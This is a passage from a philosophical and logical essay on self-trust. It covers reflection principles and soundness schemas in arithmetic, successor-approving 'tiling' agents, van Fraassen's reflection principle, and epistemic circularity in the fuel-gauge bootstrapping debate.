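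To delete them she needs a stronger schema than the one used so far, which covers one sentence at a time. The stronger schema covers properties of numbers: for every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* shows that if she adds only the sentence-by-sentence schema, however often she repeats the step, everything she proves already follows from PA together with true statements of the form "no number has property P". This is because "if PA proves φ, then φ" adds nothing new when PA proves φ, and otherwise follows from the truth that no number codes a proof of φ. Goodstein's theorem does not follow from PA and truths of this form, because the sequences get longer too quickly. From here on, she adds the stronger schema.

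### Whether accepting a theory commits one to its soundness

The implicit commitment thesis holds that anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to its soundness. Walter Dean objected in 2015 that some respectable positions in the foundations of mathematics treat one theory as a natural stopping point. Daniel Isaacson, for example, holds that PA contains exactly the arithmetical truths we can recognise from our understanding of the numbers alone, and that proving its consistency requires further concepts. Someone with this view can accept PA and decline to accept its soundness without contradicting herself.

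Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza replied in 2019 that accepting a theory always brings some commitments, such as the claim that its axioms are true. Whether it also commits one to the soundness schema depends on one's reasons for accepting the theory. Nicolai and Mateusz Łełyk later tried to derive the schema from simpler principles, in a framework that *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) summarises. Roughly, the principles are these:

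- If elementary reasoning shows that one theory proves everything another proves, then accepting the first brings all the commitments of the second.
- If elementary reasoning shows that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, then accepting the theory commits one to "φ(n) for every n".

For each particular number p, PA proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". By the first principle, adding all these statements to PA as axioms creates no new commitments. By the second principle, one is then committed to the soundness schema, the generalization that if any number codes a proof of φ, then φ.

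The second principle is close to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement of coherent quantified belief, so someone like Isaacson would object here. He could accept every instance while denying that his reasons for accepting PA extend to the generalization. The derivation does not refute him, but it shows that one can reach the schema by granting little.

Even if the thesis is true, it does not show that PA is sound, since Frege would have been committed in the same way to the soundness of his inconsistent system. Leon Horsten argued in 2021 that reflecting on a theory we accept can give us warranted belief in new principles without justifying them. On his view, the mathematician may reasonably take the step although she has no argument for it that would convince a doubter.

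The step also adds no risk. If PA is sound, its soundness schema is true, so PA₁ is sound, and by the same argument PA₂ is too. A mathematician who is 99 per cent sure that PA is sound should be just as sure that PA₁₀₀₀ is. Rewriting a program a thousand times is different, because each rewrite could introduce an error.

### Counting past the finite steps

After all the finite steps, she can combine PA, PA₁, PA₂ and the rest into a single theory. If each is sound, so is the combination, and she can add its soundness schema too. To number these further steps she needs the ordinals, which continue the whole numbers into the infinite. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, so the combined theory is PA_ω and the next is PA_ω₊₁. The ordinals continue through ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on to ω·2, and much later reach ω² and ω^ω. ε₀ is the first ordinal beyond all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω)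 and so on.

The ordinals go up forever, but nobody can go down through them forever. The first step down from ω has to be to some whole number, say a million, and then at most a million steps remain. This gives the usual proof of Goodstein's theorem. Write each number of the sequence in its current base and replace the base with ω. For the sequence from 4, the results are

ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω²·2 + ω·2, ω²·2 + ω + 5, ...

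The numbers grow because the base grows, but the ordinals fall at every step, so the sequence must end.

To add the soundness schema for PA_ω, the mathematician needs a description of that theory's axioms, so she needs a notation, which is a finite description of the ordinal that a program can use. One kind of notation is a rule for ordering the whole numbers. Their usual order has length ω. Moving 0 to the end gives 1, 2, 3, ..., 0, which has length ω + 1. Putting all the even numbers before all the odd ones gives an order of length ω·2. Many different programs describe the same ordinal, and it may be hard to tell that they do.

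### How a notation can hide the answer

In 1939, Alan Turing studied such progressions of theories and proved that for every true statement of the form "no number has property P", there is a notation for ω + 1 such that the theory at that step proves the statement. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, so if it is true, the reasoner could apparently prove it just by repeating her reflection on PA up to step ω + 1.

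The proof uses a program that lists the theories below step ω in an unusual way. At stage n, it checks the even numbers up to n. As long as each is a sum of two primes, it lists PAₙ. If it finds a counterexample, it instead lists the theory that comes one step after the whole list. (A program can refer to its own list, much as a sentence can refer to itself.) The theory after the list then supports the following argument.

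1. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is false. Then the list eventually includes the theory that comes after the list.
2. That theory proves that all the listed theories taken together are consistent.
3. So the listed theories together prove their own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem they are inconsistent.
4. But they are consistent, because their soundness schema is one of my axioms.
5. So Goldbach's conjecture is true.

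If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never finds a counterexample, so its list is just PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, and the next theory is at step ω + 1. If the conjecture is false, the list contains a theory that is supposed to come after the list, so the notation does not describe an ordinal and the theory is inconsistent. The mathematician therefore has to know that the conjecture is true before she can rely on this theory.

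This proof does not depend on the infinite series of reflections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a strange description of PA itself would serve just as well: "the usual axioms, and also 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is false". If the conjecture is true, this describes exactly the axioms of PA. But the claim that the described theory is consistent implies the conjecture. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, quotes Turing's verdict that the theorem "as usual is of no value", because whoever chooses the notation assumes the truth that the proof seems to establish.

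Turing had hoped for more from the stronger kinds of reflection. In 1962 Feferman showed that the schema for properties of numbers could fulfil this hope, but the sentence-by-sentence schema could not. With the schema for properties of numbers, every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some step below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give simpler proofs and find the exact number of steps needed for statements of each level of complexity. They regard the existence of such a bound as a negative result. Turing had considered measuring a theorem's depth by the number of steps needed to prove it, but with a free choice of notation even the hardest theorems of arithmetic need only a modest number.

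Franzén (2004) observes in *Transfinite Progressions* that many non-specialists who think about Gödel's theorem have the idea of adding consistency statements over and over. In a remark that Pakhomov and colleagues quote, he calls Feferman's result "a dramatic illustration of the role of intensionality in logic". He means that what follows from "this theory is sound" depends on how one describes the theory, as well as on which axioms it has. This affects any agent that decides whom to trust by reading code. A parent that trusts PA might be unable to approve an offspring whose program picks out the axioms of PA by the Goldbach rule, even if the two have exactly the same axioms.

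The mathematician also cannot avoid the choice by fixing one route through all the notations in advance. Feferman and Clifford Spector proved in 1962 that some routes miss truths of arithmetic however far one follows them. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Progressions of theories*, says that the completeness theorems depend on "convoluted non-standard definitions of the axioms", whereas this result does not. Other routes reach every arithmetical truth, but according to Walsh, identifying one is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

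### Accepting every member but not the whole

To prevent this kind of cheating, Kreisel proposed that the mathematician may go up to a step only after proving, at a step she has already reached, that its notation describes an ordinal. He had in mind a predicativist, someone who holds that the definition of a set may refer only to sets that are already available. Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently calculated that such a person can reach every ordinal below one called Γ₀, which is far larger than ε₀, but not Γ₀ itself. Most logicians came to accept Γ₀ as the limit of predicative reasoning.

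In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005), Weaver thinks nobody could coherently stop there. His general objection concerns a rational actor who has adopted some view of mathematics. Suppose we can show that she would accept every statement in a certain set. She should be able to see this too, and then go beyond the set, for instance by asserting that it is consistent. So the set can't have contained everything she would accept.

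In the case of Γ₀, she reaches larger and larger ordinals γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on, whose limit is Γ₀, and she gets from each to the next by essentially the same proof. Weaver argues that if she understands induction, she should conclude that the proof works every time, and so reach Γ₀. Her defenders have to say that she can take any step but can't see that she can take them all.

Kreisel answered that the general principle mentions predicative proof, which is not a predicative concept. Weaver replies that every application of the principle relies on that concept just as much. By the same reasoning, she could infer ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ" in any given case, but could not accept this as a general rule of inference. Another defence, which Weaver reconstructs from an obscure passage in Kreisel, is that the later proofs use sets that do not yet exist for her at the earlier stages. But then she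 could not get past the finite levels of her construction either, because to reach the first infinite level she has to reason about all the finite ones before building them.

Feferman defended one of his later systems by saying that a predicativist can recognise its axioms as acceptable only at the stages when they are generated. Weaver answers that the predicativist doesn't need to understand every axiom in advance, only to see that the method of generating them is valid. Conversely, a proof that a notation describes an ordinal establishes a fact about sets, and Weaver doubts that a predicativist can infer from it that the theory at that step is sound.

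Weaver allows some exceptions to his general objection. A finitist might not recognise an infinite set of statements as legitimate, and some languages can't express the consistency of the set. The actor might also see that she has an acceptable proof of each statement but be unable to accept them all, though Weaver finds it hard to imagine beliefs that would produce this. PA is in this position with Goodstein sequences, which suggests that a single theory is a poor model of a person who reflects.

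The objection is convincing against anyone who claims to have listed everything a reflective person would accept, if that person could recognise the list as hers. But it doesn't show that someone could trust all her own reasoning. Suppose she adopts Weaver's advice as a policy and asserts the consistency of any set whose members she can show she would accept. If she could apply the policy to everything she will ever accept, she would be certain that her own beliefs are consistent, which is the assumption that led Chalmers's reasoner into a contradiction. So she can go beyond any set of her beliefs that she can survey in this way, but she can never survey everything she accepts.

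### Endless descent and the false sentence it needs

An agent that builds successors has the opposite problem, since it needs a hierarchy it can go down without reaching the bottom. Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which proves the soundness schema for the next. In simplified form, Tₙ adds to PA the claims that some number codes a contradiction in ZF and that PA_c₋ₙ is sound, where c is the smallest such number.

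Tₙ can then prove by calculation that no number up to n + 1 codes a contradiction in ZF, so c is larger and there are still steps left. Tₙ also asserts that PA_c₋ₙ is sound. PA_c₋ₙ includes the soundness schema for the theory one step lower and can verify which number c is, so it proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ asserts. Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. The agents count down from c and never reach the end, because no actual number is c. Each of them can still prove the soundness of PA₅ or PA₁₀₀₀, so in that respect no agent is weaker than its parent.

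The drawback is that every agent in the sequence believes ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. This belief could do damage. Suppose an agent can start a machine that searches for contradictions in ZF and brings about the goal G when it finds one. The agent can prove that the search will succeed, so it is allowed to start the machine and wait, almost certainly forever.

A cleverer series of theories would not have avoided such errors. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) prove that no program can list an endless series of theories in which the first is sound for statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ...", and each proves that the next is sound for statements of that form. A program can list Herreshoff's series, and each theory in it proves the next one sound for all arithmetic statements. So its first theory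 had to prove something false. Leaving out the first few theories would not help, because the theorem also applies to the rest.

The proof turns Gödel's second theorem against the whole series. Let D be the statement that there is a series of the forbidden kind, and add D to a weak theory of arithmetic. In the resulting theory one can argue:

1. By D, there is such a series T₀, T₁, T₂, ...
2. In the rest of the series, T₁, T₂, ..., each theory still proves that the next is sound. This fact is simple enough that T₀, being sound for statements of the given form, is consistent with it.
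3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound.
4. So it is consistent to suppose that T₁, T₂, ... is a series of the forbidden kind.
5. So the weak theory is consistent with D.

The weak theory with D added has now proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and D is false.

Endless descents exist if each theory has to prove less about the next. Pakhomov and Walsh construct one in which each theory proves that the next is sound for statements of the form "for every x there is a y", which is the form of Goodstein's theorem. If each theory only has to prove that the next is consistent, all the theories can be entirely sound. A parent that relies only on its offspring's conclusions of the form "this will never cause an accident" could use such a series, because a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic proves no false statements of this form. However, Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and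 Robert Solovay showed that, for any such series, basic arithmetic cannot prove that each theory proves the next consistent.

At the other extreme are theories that can also talk about sets of numbers. If each theory must be sound for statements about all such sets, and must prove that the next theory is too, there is no endless descent, not even one that no program could list. Logicians can then rank every such theory by how far one can descend from it. The known endless descents also all involve artificial theories, which logicians constructed for the purpose with self-reference or similar tricks. The theories mathematicians actually use seem to fall into a single order of strength in which every descent ends, though Walsh says nobody can state this as a theorem without a definition of "natural". An agent that chose its successors' theories from the ones people find natural would therefore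 eventually run out of theories.

### A number of steps left open

Fallenstein's repair, which the tiling paper also presents, avoids the false sentence. All the agents share one theory, which adds to PA a symbol κ for some unspecified whole number. In place of the soundness schema, it has an axiom for every statement φ(κ):

if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

This theory is consistent if PA is sound. When κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true, so every theorem is true for κ = 0. This makes the axioms true for κ = 1, so every theorem is true for κ = 1 as well. The same argument works for every later value.

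Suppose agents have to keep a reactor safe, and each may act only on a proof that the reactor will be safe for the next κ days. A parent wants to hand over to an offspring tomorrow. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. Otherwise, it checks that the reactor is safe today. Tomorrow the offspring will act only on a proof that the reactor will be safe for κ days, from which the parent can infer that it will be safe for κ − 1 days. Adding today makes κ days, so the parent may build the offspring, which can later approve a successor in the same way. Since the theory's theorems are true for every value of κ, the reactor is safe for any number of days.

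This is tiling with one theory and no false beliefs. Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem doesn't rule it out because no agent proves that its successor is sound. Each agent proves only that its successor's theorems hold with κ lowered by one. When the successor proves a theorem that doesn't mention κ, such as one about prime numbers, the parent can conclude that the theorem is true if κ is above 0. The parent's reflective trust therefore depends on a condition it can never prove, since proving that κ is above 0 would give it the whole soundness schema for arithmetic and, by Löb's theorem, a contradiction.

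### How far the model fits people

A mathematician who expects to reflect as often as she needs to, without saying how often, resembles Fallenstein's agent. But most of the trust mathematicians place in each other needs only one step. Someone who believes that ZF with the axiom of choice is sound can rely on any ordinary theorem that she or a colleague will prove next year, without needing a false belief or infinite ordinals. Löb's theorem never seemed to forbid this useful kind of trust, because the belief in soundness is not part of the theory she trusts. Such trust therefore doesn't support the premise, in the argument from human reasoners, that people have the kind of trust the theorem seems to rule out.

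The model fits real mathematicians less well in requiring the reasoner to have a description of any theory she reflects on. Turing's example shows that the wrong description can make her new axiom useless or inconsistent. Many mathematicians could not list the axioms of ZF from memory, and they trust colleagues without asking which axioms those colleagues use. They seem to rely on a general impression that the methods of their field work, which is not about any particular theory.

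Next year she may also accept an axiom she has not yet thought of, or be persuaded by a kind of argument new to her. Her steps so far do not cover conclusions that depend on either. She could promise to reflect again when the time comes, and she might well be right to, but she would then be judging the new theory after grasping it. The parent program has to approve its offspring before it can grasp the new theory.

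## Should people defer to their own future beliefs?

A mathematician cannot judge next year's axioms and arguments today, but she can ask how closely her present beliefs should follow the ones she expects to have. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave an answer in "Belief and the Will" (1984). If she supposes that she will be 90 per cent sure of something next year, then on that supposition she should be 90 per cent sure of it now. In symbols,

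Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r,

where Cr₀ is her credence now, Cr₁ is her credence at the later time, and the bar means "on the supposition that". This is van Fraassen's reflection principle.

Suppose a mathematician is running a computer search that will finish tomorrow, and she thinks it equally likely to leave her 90 per cent or 30 per cent sure of a lemma. Under the reflection principle, she should be 60 per cent sure today, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Her present credence should equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. She can expect her credence to change, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

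### The betting argument

Van Fraassen argued that anyone who breaks the principle will accept a Dutch book, a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Assume that someone who is 60 per cent sure of the lemma will buy or sell, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if the lemma is true. Our mathematician breaks the principle by being only 60 per cent sure of the lemma on the supposition that she will be 90 per cent sure tomorrow. A bookmaker who knows her credences but nothing else about the lemma offers her three bets.

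1. Today she sells him a ticket on the lemma for $60. The sale is off unless she is 90 per cent sure tomorrow.
2. Today they also bet $15 at even odds on what she will think. She wins if she is 90 per cent sure tomorrow and loses otherwise. She gives this a probability of one half, so the odds seem fair to her.
3. If she is 90 per cent sure tomorrow, she buys a ticket on the lemma from him for $90.

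If she does become 90 per cent sure, the two tickets cancel out whether or not the lemma is true. She has paid $30 more than she received and won $15 on the second bet, so she loses $15 overall. If she does not become 90 per cent sure, the first sale is cancelled, the third transaction never happens, and she loses $15 on the second bet. In general, if her credence in A on the supposition is n, and her credence that the supposition will come true is d, the bookmaker can make d(r − n) for every dollar a ticket pays. If n is greater than r, he takes the other side of each bet.

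David Lewis had already used almost the same bets to defend conditionalization, the rule that after learning E, one's credence in A should equal one's earlier credence in A given E. Betting arguments that spread the bets over time are especially controversial, partly because they seem to prove too much, as *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) explains. If van Fraassen's principle is wrong, the bets that support it must be misleading, and the bets that support conditionalization may be misleading too.

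### Expected irrationality and expected loss of evidence

The principle seems wrong in some cases. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample, most of which involve people who expect to become irrational or lose evidence.

In 1991 David Christensen gave an example of the first kind, a drug called LSQ that makes people 99 per cent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will soon take it, the principle requires you to be 99 per cent sure now that you can fly, which is absurd. A bookmaker could exploit you by buying tickets on your ability to fly for almost nothing today and selling them back to you at $99 after you take the drug. But believing today that you can fly would be a poor way to protect your money. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that a person who sees such a series of bets coming will refuse the first one, though Briggs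 thinks Brian Skyrms answered them convincingly.

Van Fraassen (1995), in a reply that did not use the betting argument, observed that most of the early criticisms resembled the story of Ulysses. Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would disorder his mind, so he did not let his later wishes guide him.

William Talbott's example, also from 1991, involves forgetting rather than irrationality. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that in time you will forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. You will then be 10 per cent sure that you had it tonight. That will be reasonable once you have forgotten, but it would be foolish to be only 10 per cent sure now, while you are eating it.

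In 2003, Frank Arntzenius described a case in which you lose certainty without forgetting anything. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of a mountain journey. You end up going by the mountains, and you are certain of this while you walk. But you know that on arrival you will be only 50 per cent sure, because you would have the same memories if you had come by sea.

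Philosophers disagree about whether you should lose confidence on arriving in Shangri-La. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, imagines that you build an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat. On Monday, before the work begins, you are confident that you are not a brain in a vat. On Friday you switch the duplicate on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. Your evidence may now fit equally well with your being the original or the duplicate, but Schwarz thinks you should stay confident, because you have learned nothing that you would have counted on Monday as evidence against your belief. You could also foresee that becoming unsure would move you away from the truth. By the same reasoning, the traveller who took the mountain path should remain certain of it. Shangri-La would then be, like the drug case, one where someone expects to respond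 badly to her situation.

### Discounting for expected distortion

Expected loss of evidence is the easier problem to repair. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, proposes that if you trust an adviser's judgement completely, you should believe roughly what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. You can treat your later self as such an adviser. If someone told her about the spaghetti on your plate, she would be sure of it too, so you have no reason to lower your credence to 10 per cent. This proposal does not help with LSQ, which damages the judgement itself. Spohn (2023) likewise limits van Fraassen's principle to later selves who have learned something, excluding those who are tired, brainwashed or confused by drugs.

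Briggs derives the principle from the laws of probability, but only for someone who is certain that she will update by conditionalization and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. The proof also assumes that she knows her own credences, that she is certain conditionalization is the right rule, and that exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence will turn up.

The computer search shows why it works. Suppose the search has three possible outcomes, and today the mathematician is 90 per cent sure of the lemma given the first, 90 per cent given the second, and 30 per cent given the third. If she is certain that she will update correctly, then for her, being 90 per cent sure tomorrow amounts to the search having the first or second outcome. She is 90 per cent sure of the lemma given either one, so she is 90 per cent sure given that one of them occurs.

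Almost nobody is certain of updating correctly, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Dᵣ, the expected distortion, is how far she now expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will then support. In an example of Maher's, you are 90 per cent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed. He is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he tells you heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a 5 per cent chance that he has guessed correctly. So on the supposition that you will be certain of heads, you should now be 95 per cent sure of it, and the expected distortion is 0.05.

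In the LSQ case, if nothing you could learn would justify believing that you can fly, the discount completely cancels the drug's effect on your credence. Briggs also considers a version in which God might announce that you can fly, and the drug would make you believe that this had happened. The discount then depends on how likely you think the drug is compared with the announcement.

The formula holds for anyone with coherent credences, because Dᵣ equals the difference between r and the credence on the left. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which also follows from the laws of probability and is useful because it breaks a difficult calculation into easier ones. The formula implies that a person who is nearly certain that she will reason well should come close to obeying van Fraassen's principle. But she needs other evidence to judge how well she will reason.

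Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock thought that a fallible person could obey the principle without a discount. Their "Rational Joe" makes mistakes, but he expects to overestimate his evidence as much as he underestimates it, so he expects his later credences to be right on average. Briggs replies that this is a lucky coincidence, which arises because Joe doesn't know how he will go wrong. A further problem is that errors that cancel on average need not cancel at each level of confidence. Suppose Joe's credence tomorrow is equally likely to be 10 points above or 10 points below what his evidence supports. If he ends up 99 per cent sure, his credence cannot be 10 points too low, so his evidence must support only 89 per cent.

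### Self-doubt and incoherence

If it is sometimes right to break van Fraassen's principle, the betting argument must be flawed. Christensen argued that it fails because a person's beliefs at different times do not have to fit together, any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan or draw inferences without some agreement between their earlier and later beliefs.

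Briggs instead distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of the lemma and also 60 per cent sure that it is false will pay $120 for two tickets that together pay $100. Those tickets lose money in every situation, whatever she believes. By contrast, suppose the mathematician turns out to be 30 per cent sure tomorrow and loses her $15. If she had become 90 per cent sure instead, and the lemma had been false, the two bets she actually made would have earned her $75. She would lose in that situation only because her beliefs there would also have led her to make the third bet. The bets against the mathematician therefore show that she suspects herself of reasoning badly, not that her credences contradict each other, and people often have good reason for that suspicion.

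Briggs finds that the bets against someone who breaks the rule of conditionalization do reveal incoherence, and so defends that rule but gives up the unqualified reflection principle. This finding assumes that the person cannot be mistaken about what evidence she has received. The debate over such assumptions continues in van Fraassen's *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), which discusses Michael Rescorla's study of agents who know their own minds less perfectly.

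### A comparison with the soundness schema

Briggs's two conditions are themselves a form of self-trust, because someone who is certain that she will reason correctly from true evidence accepts her later conclusions before seeing them. The proof therefore gives no reason for self-trust to someone who lacks it. Reasoning well is not enough to meet the conditions, and a perfect reasoner who doubts herself can break van Fraassen's principle. Van Fraassen argued in 1995 that anyone who conditionalizes must satisfy the principle, but Jonathan Weisberg objected that this confuses the opinions a person might actually reach with the opinions she thinks she might reach.

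Like van Fraassen's principle, the soundness schema applies to conclusions that nobody has reached yet. But a parent program that accepts the schema can infer φ from "T proves φ" and treat φ as established, whereas van Fraassen's principle gives the mathematician only a credence conditional on a supposition.

The difference almost disappears when r = 1. She is then certain that if she becomes certain of A, A is true. This is the soundness schema with certainty in place of provability. If she will also know exactly what she is certain of, she has the same problem as Smullyan's conceited reasoner.

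The principle can fail even at lower credences. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "tomorrow my credence in G will be below one half". A credence below one half would make G true and any other credence would make it false, so the principle fails for G whatever the value of r, and at least one of Briggs's assumptions must fail too. Even an ideal reasoner therefore cannot trust herself in this way about every sentence, which is why the self-trust theorem for logical inductors guarantees such trust only approximately. But the mathematician can violate the principle for G and still obey it for her lemma, whereas a formal theory that proves its whole soundness schema proves every sentence.

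### Next year's theorems

Van Fraassen's principle applies to one statement at a time. A mathematician does not know what she will prove next year, but she can apply the principle to a statement such as "the first theorem I publish next year is true". If she thinks that one in 50 of the results she is certain of contains a serious mistake, then, supposing she will be certain of this theorem, she should now be 98 per cent sure that it is true. She breaks the principle, with an expected distortion of 0.02, and by Briggs's standard she is reasonably self-doubting.

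Briggs's proof cannot show that a mathematician should do any better, because it assumes coherent credences, and a reasoner with coherent credences learns nothing from a new theorem. The mathematician's trust in her future theorems has to come from her track record or from what she knows about how mathematicians work.

Deferring to one's future beliefs can be reasonable even if one will have forgotten some of the evidence for them. Schwarz mentions a person who heard from a renowned biologist that frogs have three livers, and years later still believes it but no longer remembers why. The belief may itself be evidence, if the person usually has good grounds for beliefs of this sort. A mathematician who remembers a theorem but not its proof is in a similar position.

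The principle can also require someone to be less confident today. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who seems to have strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists like her come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Bovens intended this as a counterexample to the principle, since expecting contrary evidence seems different from having it. Briggs disagrees, arguing that the scientist should lower her confidence now if she expects the later evidence to be true and not misleading. A mathematician who believes she has solved a famous problem should do the same if she knows that most such solutions turn out to be wrong once other people read them.

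### Leaving a decision to a later self

A credence of 98 per cent is useful to an agent that maximizes expected utility, but not to the parent program in the tiling paper, which may act only on proofs. Suppose the mathematician can spend the year on a risky project, worth 100 if the lemma is true and nothing if it is false, or on a safe project worth 50. If she has to choose today, when she is 60 per cent sure of the lemma, she should take the risky project, which has an expected value of 60. If she waits for the search and satisfies van Fraassen's principle, there is an even chance that she will end up 90 per cent sure or 30 per cent sure. In the first case she will choose the risky project, with an expected value of 90, and in the second she will choose the safe one. Waiting has an expected value of 70, so she should leave the decision to her later self.

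If she thinks her change of confidence won't be evidence about the risky project, that project is still worth 60 tomorrow, whatever she then believes. Waiting gives her an even chance of choosing either that project or the safe one, for an average of 55. She should therefore commit to the risky project today, as Ulysses committed himself by having his crew tie him to the mast.

Demski and colleagues had to assume that their agent expects the choice it will freely make later to be at least as good as the best choice it could fix now. In simple cases like this one, van Fraassen's principle supplies that assumption. It is still an assumption about the agent's own reasoning, but a record of past credences and outcomes can support or undermine it. Even small distortions can add up over a long series of successors, though. If each successor were 0.001 more confident than its predecessor would think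 justified, the five-hundredth could be 50 percentage points more confident than the first would accept.

A change in the method of reasoning is harder to judge. Briggs imagines an agnostic who might enrol at William James University, where every professor thinks that people may choose what to believe. She is 90 per cent sure that studying there would turn her into a theist. She should discount that later belief if she thinks the university would corrupt her judgement, but defer to the belief if she thinks she would learn to notice evidence she now misses. Briggs's account does not cover a student who might learn good reasons to question conditionalization, because Briggs judges every later belief by that rule. A mathematician who expects to adopt a new kind of argument may be in the same position, and so may an agent whose successor will reason by different rules.

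## Can trust in one's own faculties be justified without circularity?

A mathematician can estimate how far to trust her future theorems by looking at her record. To do this, she has to remember what she proved, read the reports of any mistakes, and calculate her success rate. If her memory, eyesight or reasoning were bad, her estimate might be bad too. The argument from human reasoners works only if her trust in herself is reasonable, so it matters whether anything can support that trust without presupposing it.

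### Checking the senses by using the senses

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. Suppose someone reports a goldfinch outside the window. I can go and look, but then I rely on my own senses. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Pointing out that perception leads to successful predictions doesn't help either, since somebody has to see that they came true.

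Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are probably all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. Deduction is an especially clear case, because any proof that deduction preserves truth is itself a deduction.

Suppose I take a large sample of people's perceptual beliefs, find that 97 per cent are true, and infer that perception is reliable. The argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion isn't among its premises. But I can tell which beliefs are true only by using my senses, so in practice I already accept that my senses are reliable, even if I have never put this into words. Alston calls this epistemic circularity.

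Alston claims that such an argument can still justify its conclusion, provided that what I seem to see justifies my beliefs when I have no reason for doubt, even if I have not first justified my trust in my senses. He defends this condition with a regress argument. If seeing a tree justifies my belief only when combined with a justified belief that sight is reliable, one can ask why that combination should be enough without a further belief that it is reliable too. The demand for further beliefs has to stop somewhere, and Alston sees no reason to require even the first one.

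A circular argument cannot persuade someone who really doubts her senses, because she will reject its premises. Nor can anyone show that all her beliefs are justified. We can justify any one belief as thoroughly as we like, but doing so relies on other beliefs that also need justifying. Alston compares this to tying things down with ropes, where each rope needs another rope to hold it.

This supports much of the argument from human reasoners, since a mathematician could be reasonable in trusting her faculties without being able to prove them reliable. But her trust is reasonable only if they really are reliable. Alston later admitted that if crystal ball gazing is reliable, a gazer can likewise use its track record to show that it is.

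### Ten readings of a fuel gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose reasoning seems plainly worthless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out the debate that followed. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge. She has no evidence that it is reliable, but she believes whatever it shows. One day she decides to find out how reliable it is, and reasons as follows.

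1. The gauge reads "full". She can see this.
2. The tank is full. She believes this because of the gauge.
3. So the gauge is right this time.
4. After ten such checks, the gauge has been right ten times out of ten.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

This procedure is called bootstrapping. Roxanne would have given a gauge stuck on "full" the same perfect score. Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief amounts to knowledge if it is true and a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge, her eyesight and her use of induction are all reliable, so a reliabilist seems forced to say that she knows line 5. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises for any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable.

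Roxanne has observed only ten readings, and her method counts every reading as correct. A perfect score was therefore certain whether or not the gauge worked, so it should not change her opinion of the gauge. Suppose instead that she had checked each reading with a dipstick, and that a broken gauge would agree with the dipstick one time in four by chance. The probability of a broken gauge agreeing ten times in a row would be about one in a million, so ten agreements would be strong evidence that the gauge worked.

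Philosophers who agree that Roxanne has gone wrong disagree about where.

- Line 2 fails if a source can give knowledge only to someone who already knows that it is reliable. Roxanne doesn't know this, so she doesn't know that the tank is full.
- The generalization from line 4 to line 5 fails if facts learned from the gauge cannot combine with facts about her own readings to support a claim about the gauge. Peter Markie's *Easy knowledge* attributes this restriction to Cohen and offers a solution that does without it.
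- Line 5 gains no support from the argument on the view of Crispin Wright. Wright (2012), in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement*, distinguishes having a warrant for a conclusion from acquiring one by an argument. If Roxanne needs a warrant to trust the gauge before she can accept line 2, her argument cannot give her that warrant for the first time.
- Line 5 is not knowledge if knowing something requires that one would not believe it if it were false. Roxanne would have believed in the gauge even if it had been broken.

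Nobody in the story doubts the gauge. Roxanne has no information about its reliability, and she still seems to have none at the end. This counts against the reply that every line of the argument holds and that its only fault is that it can't convince a doubter. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, also finds the attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge inadequate, and blames a more general form of epistemic circularity.

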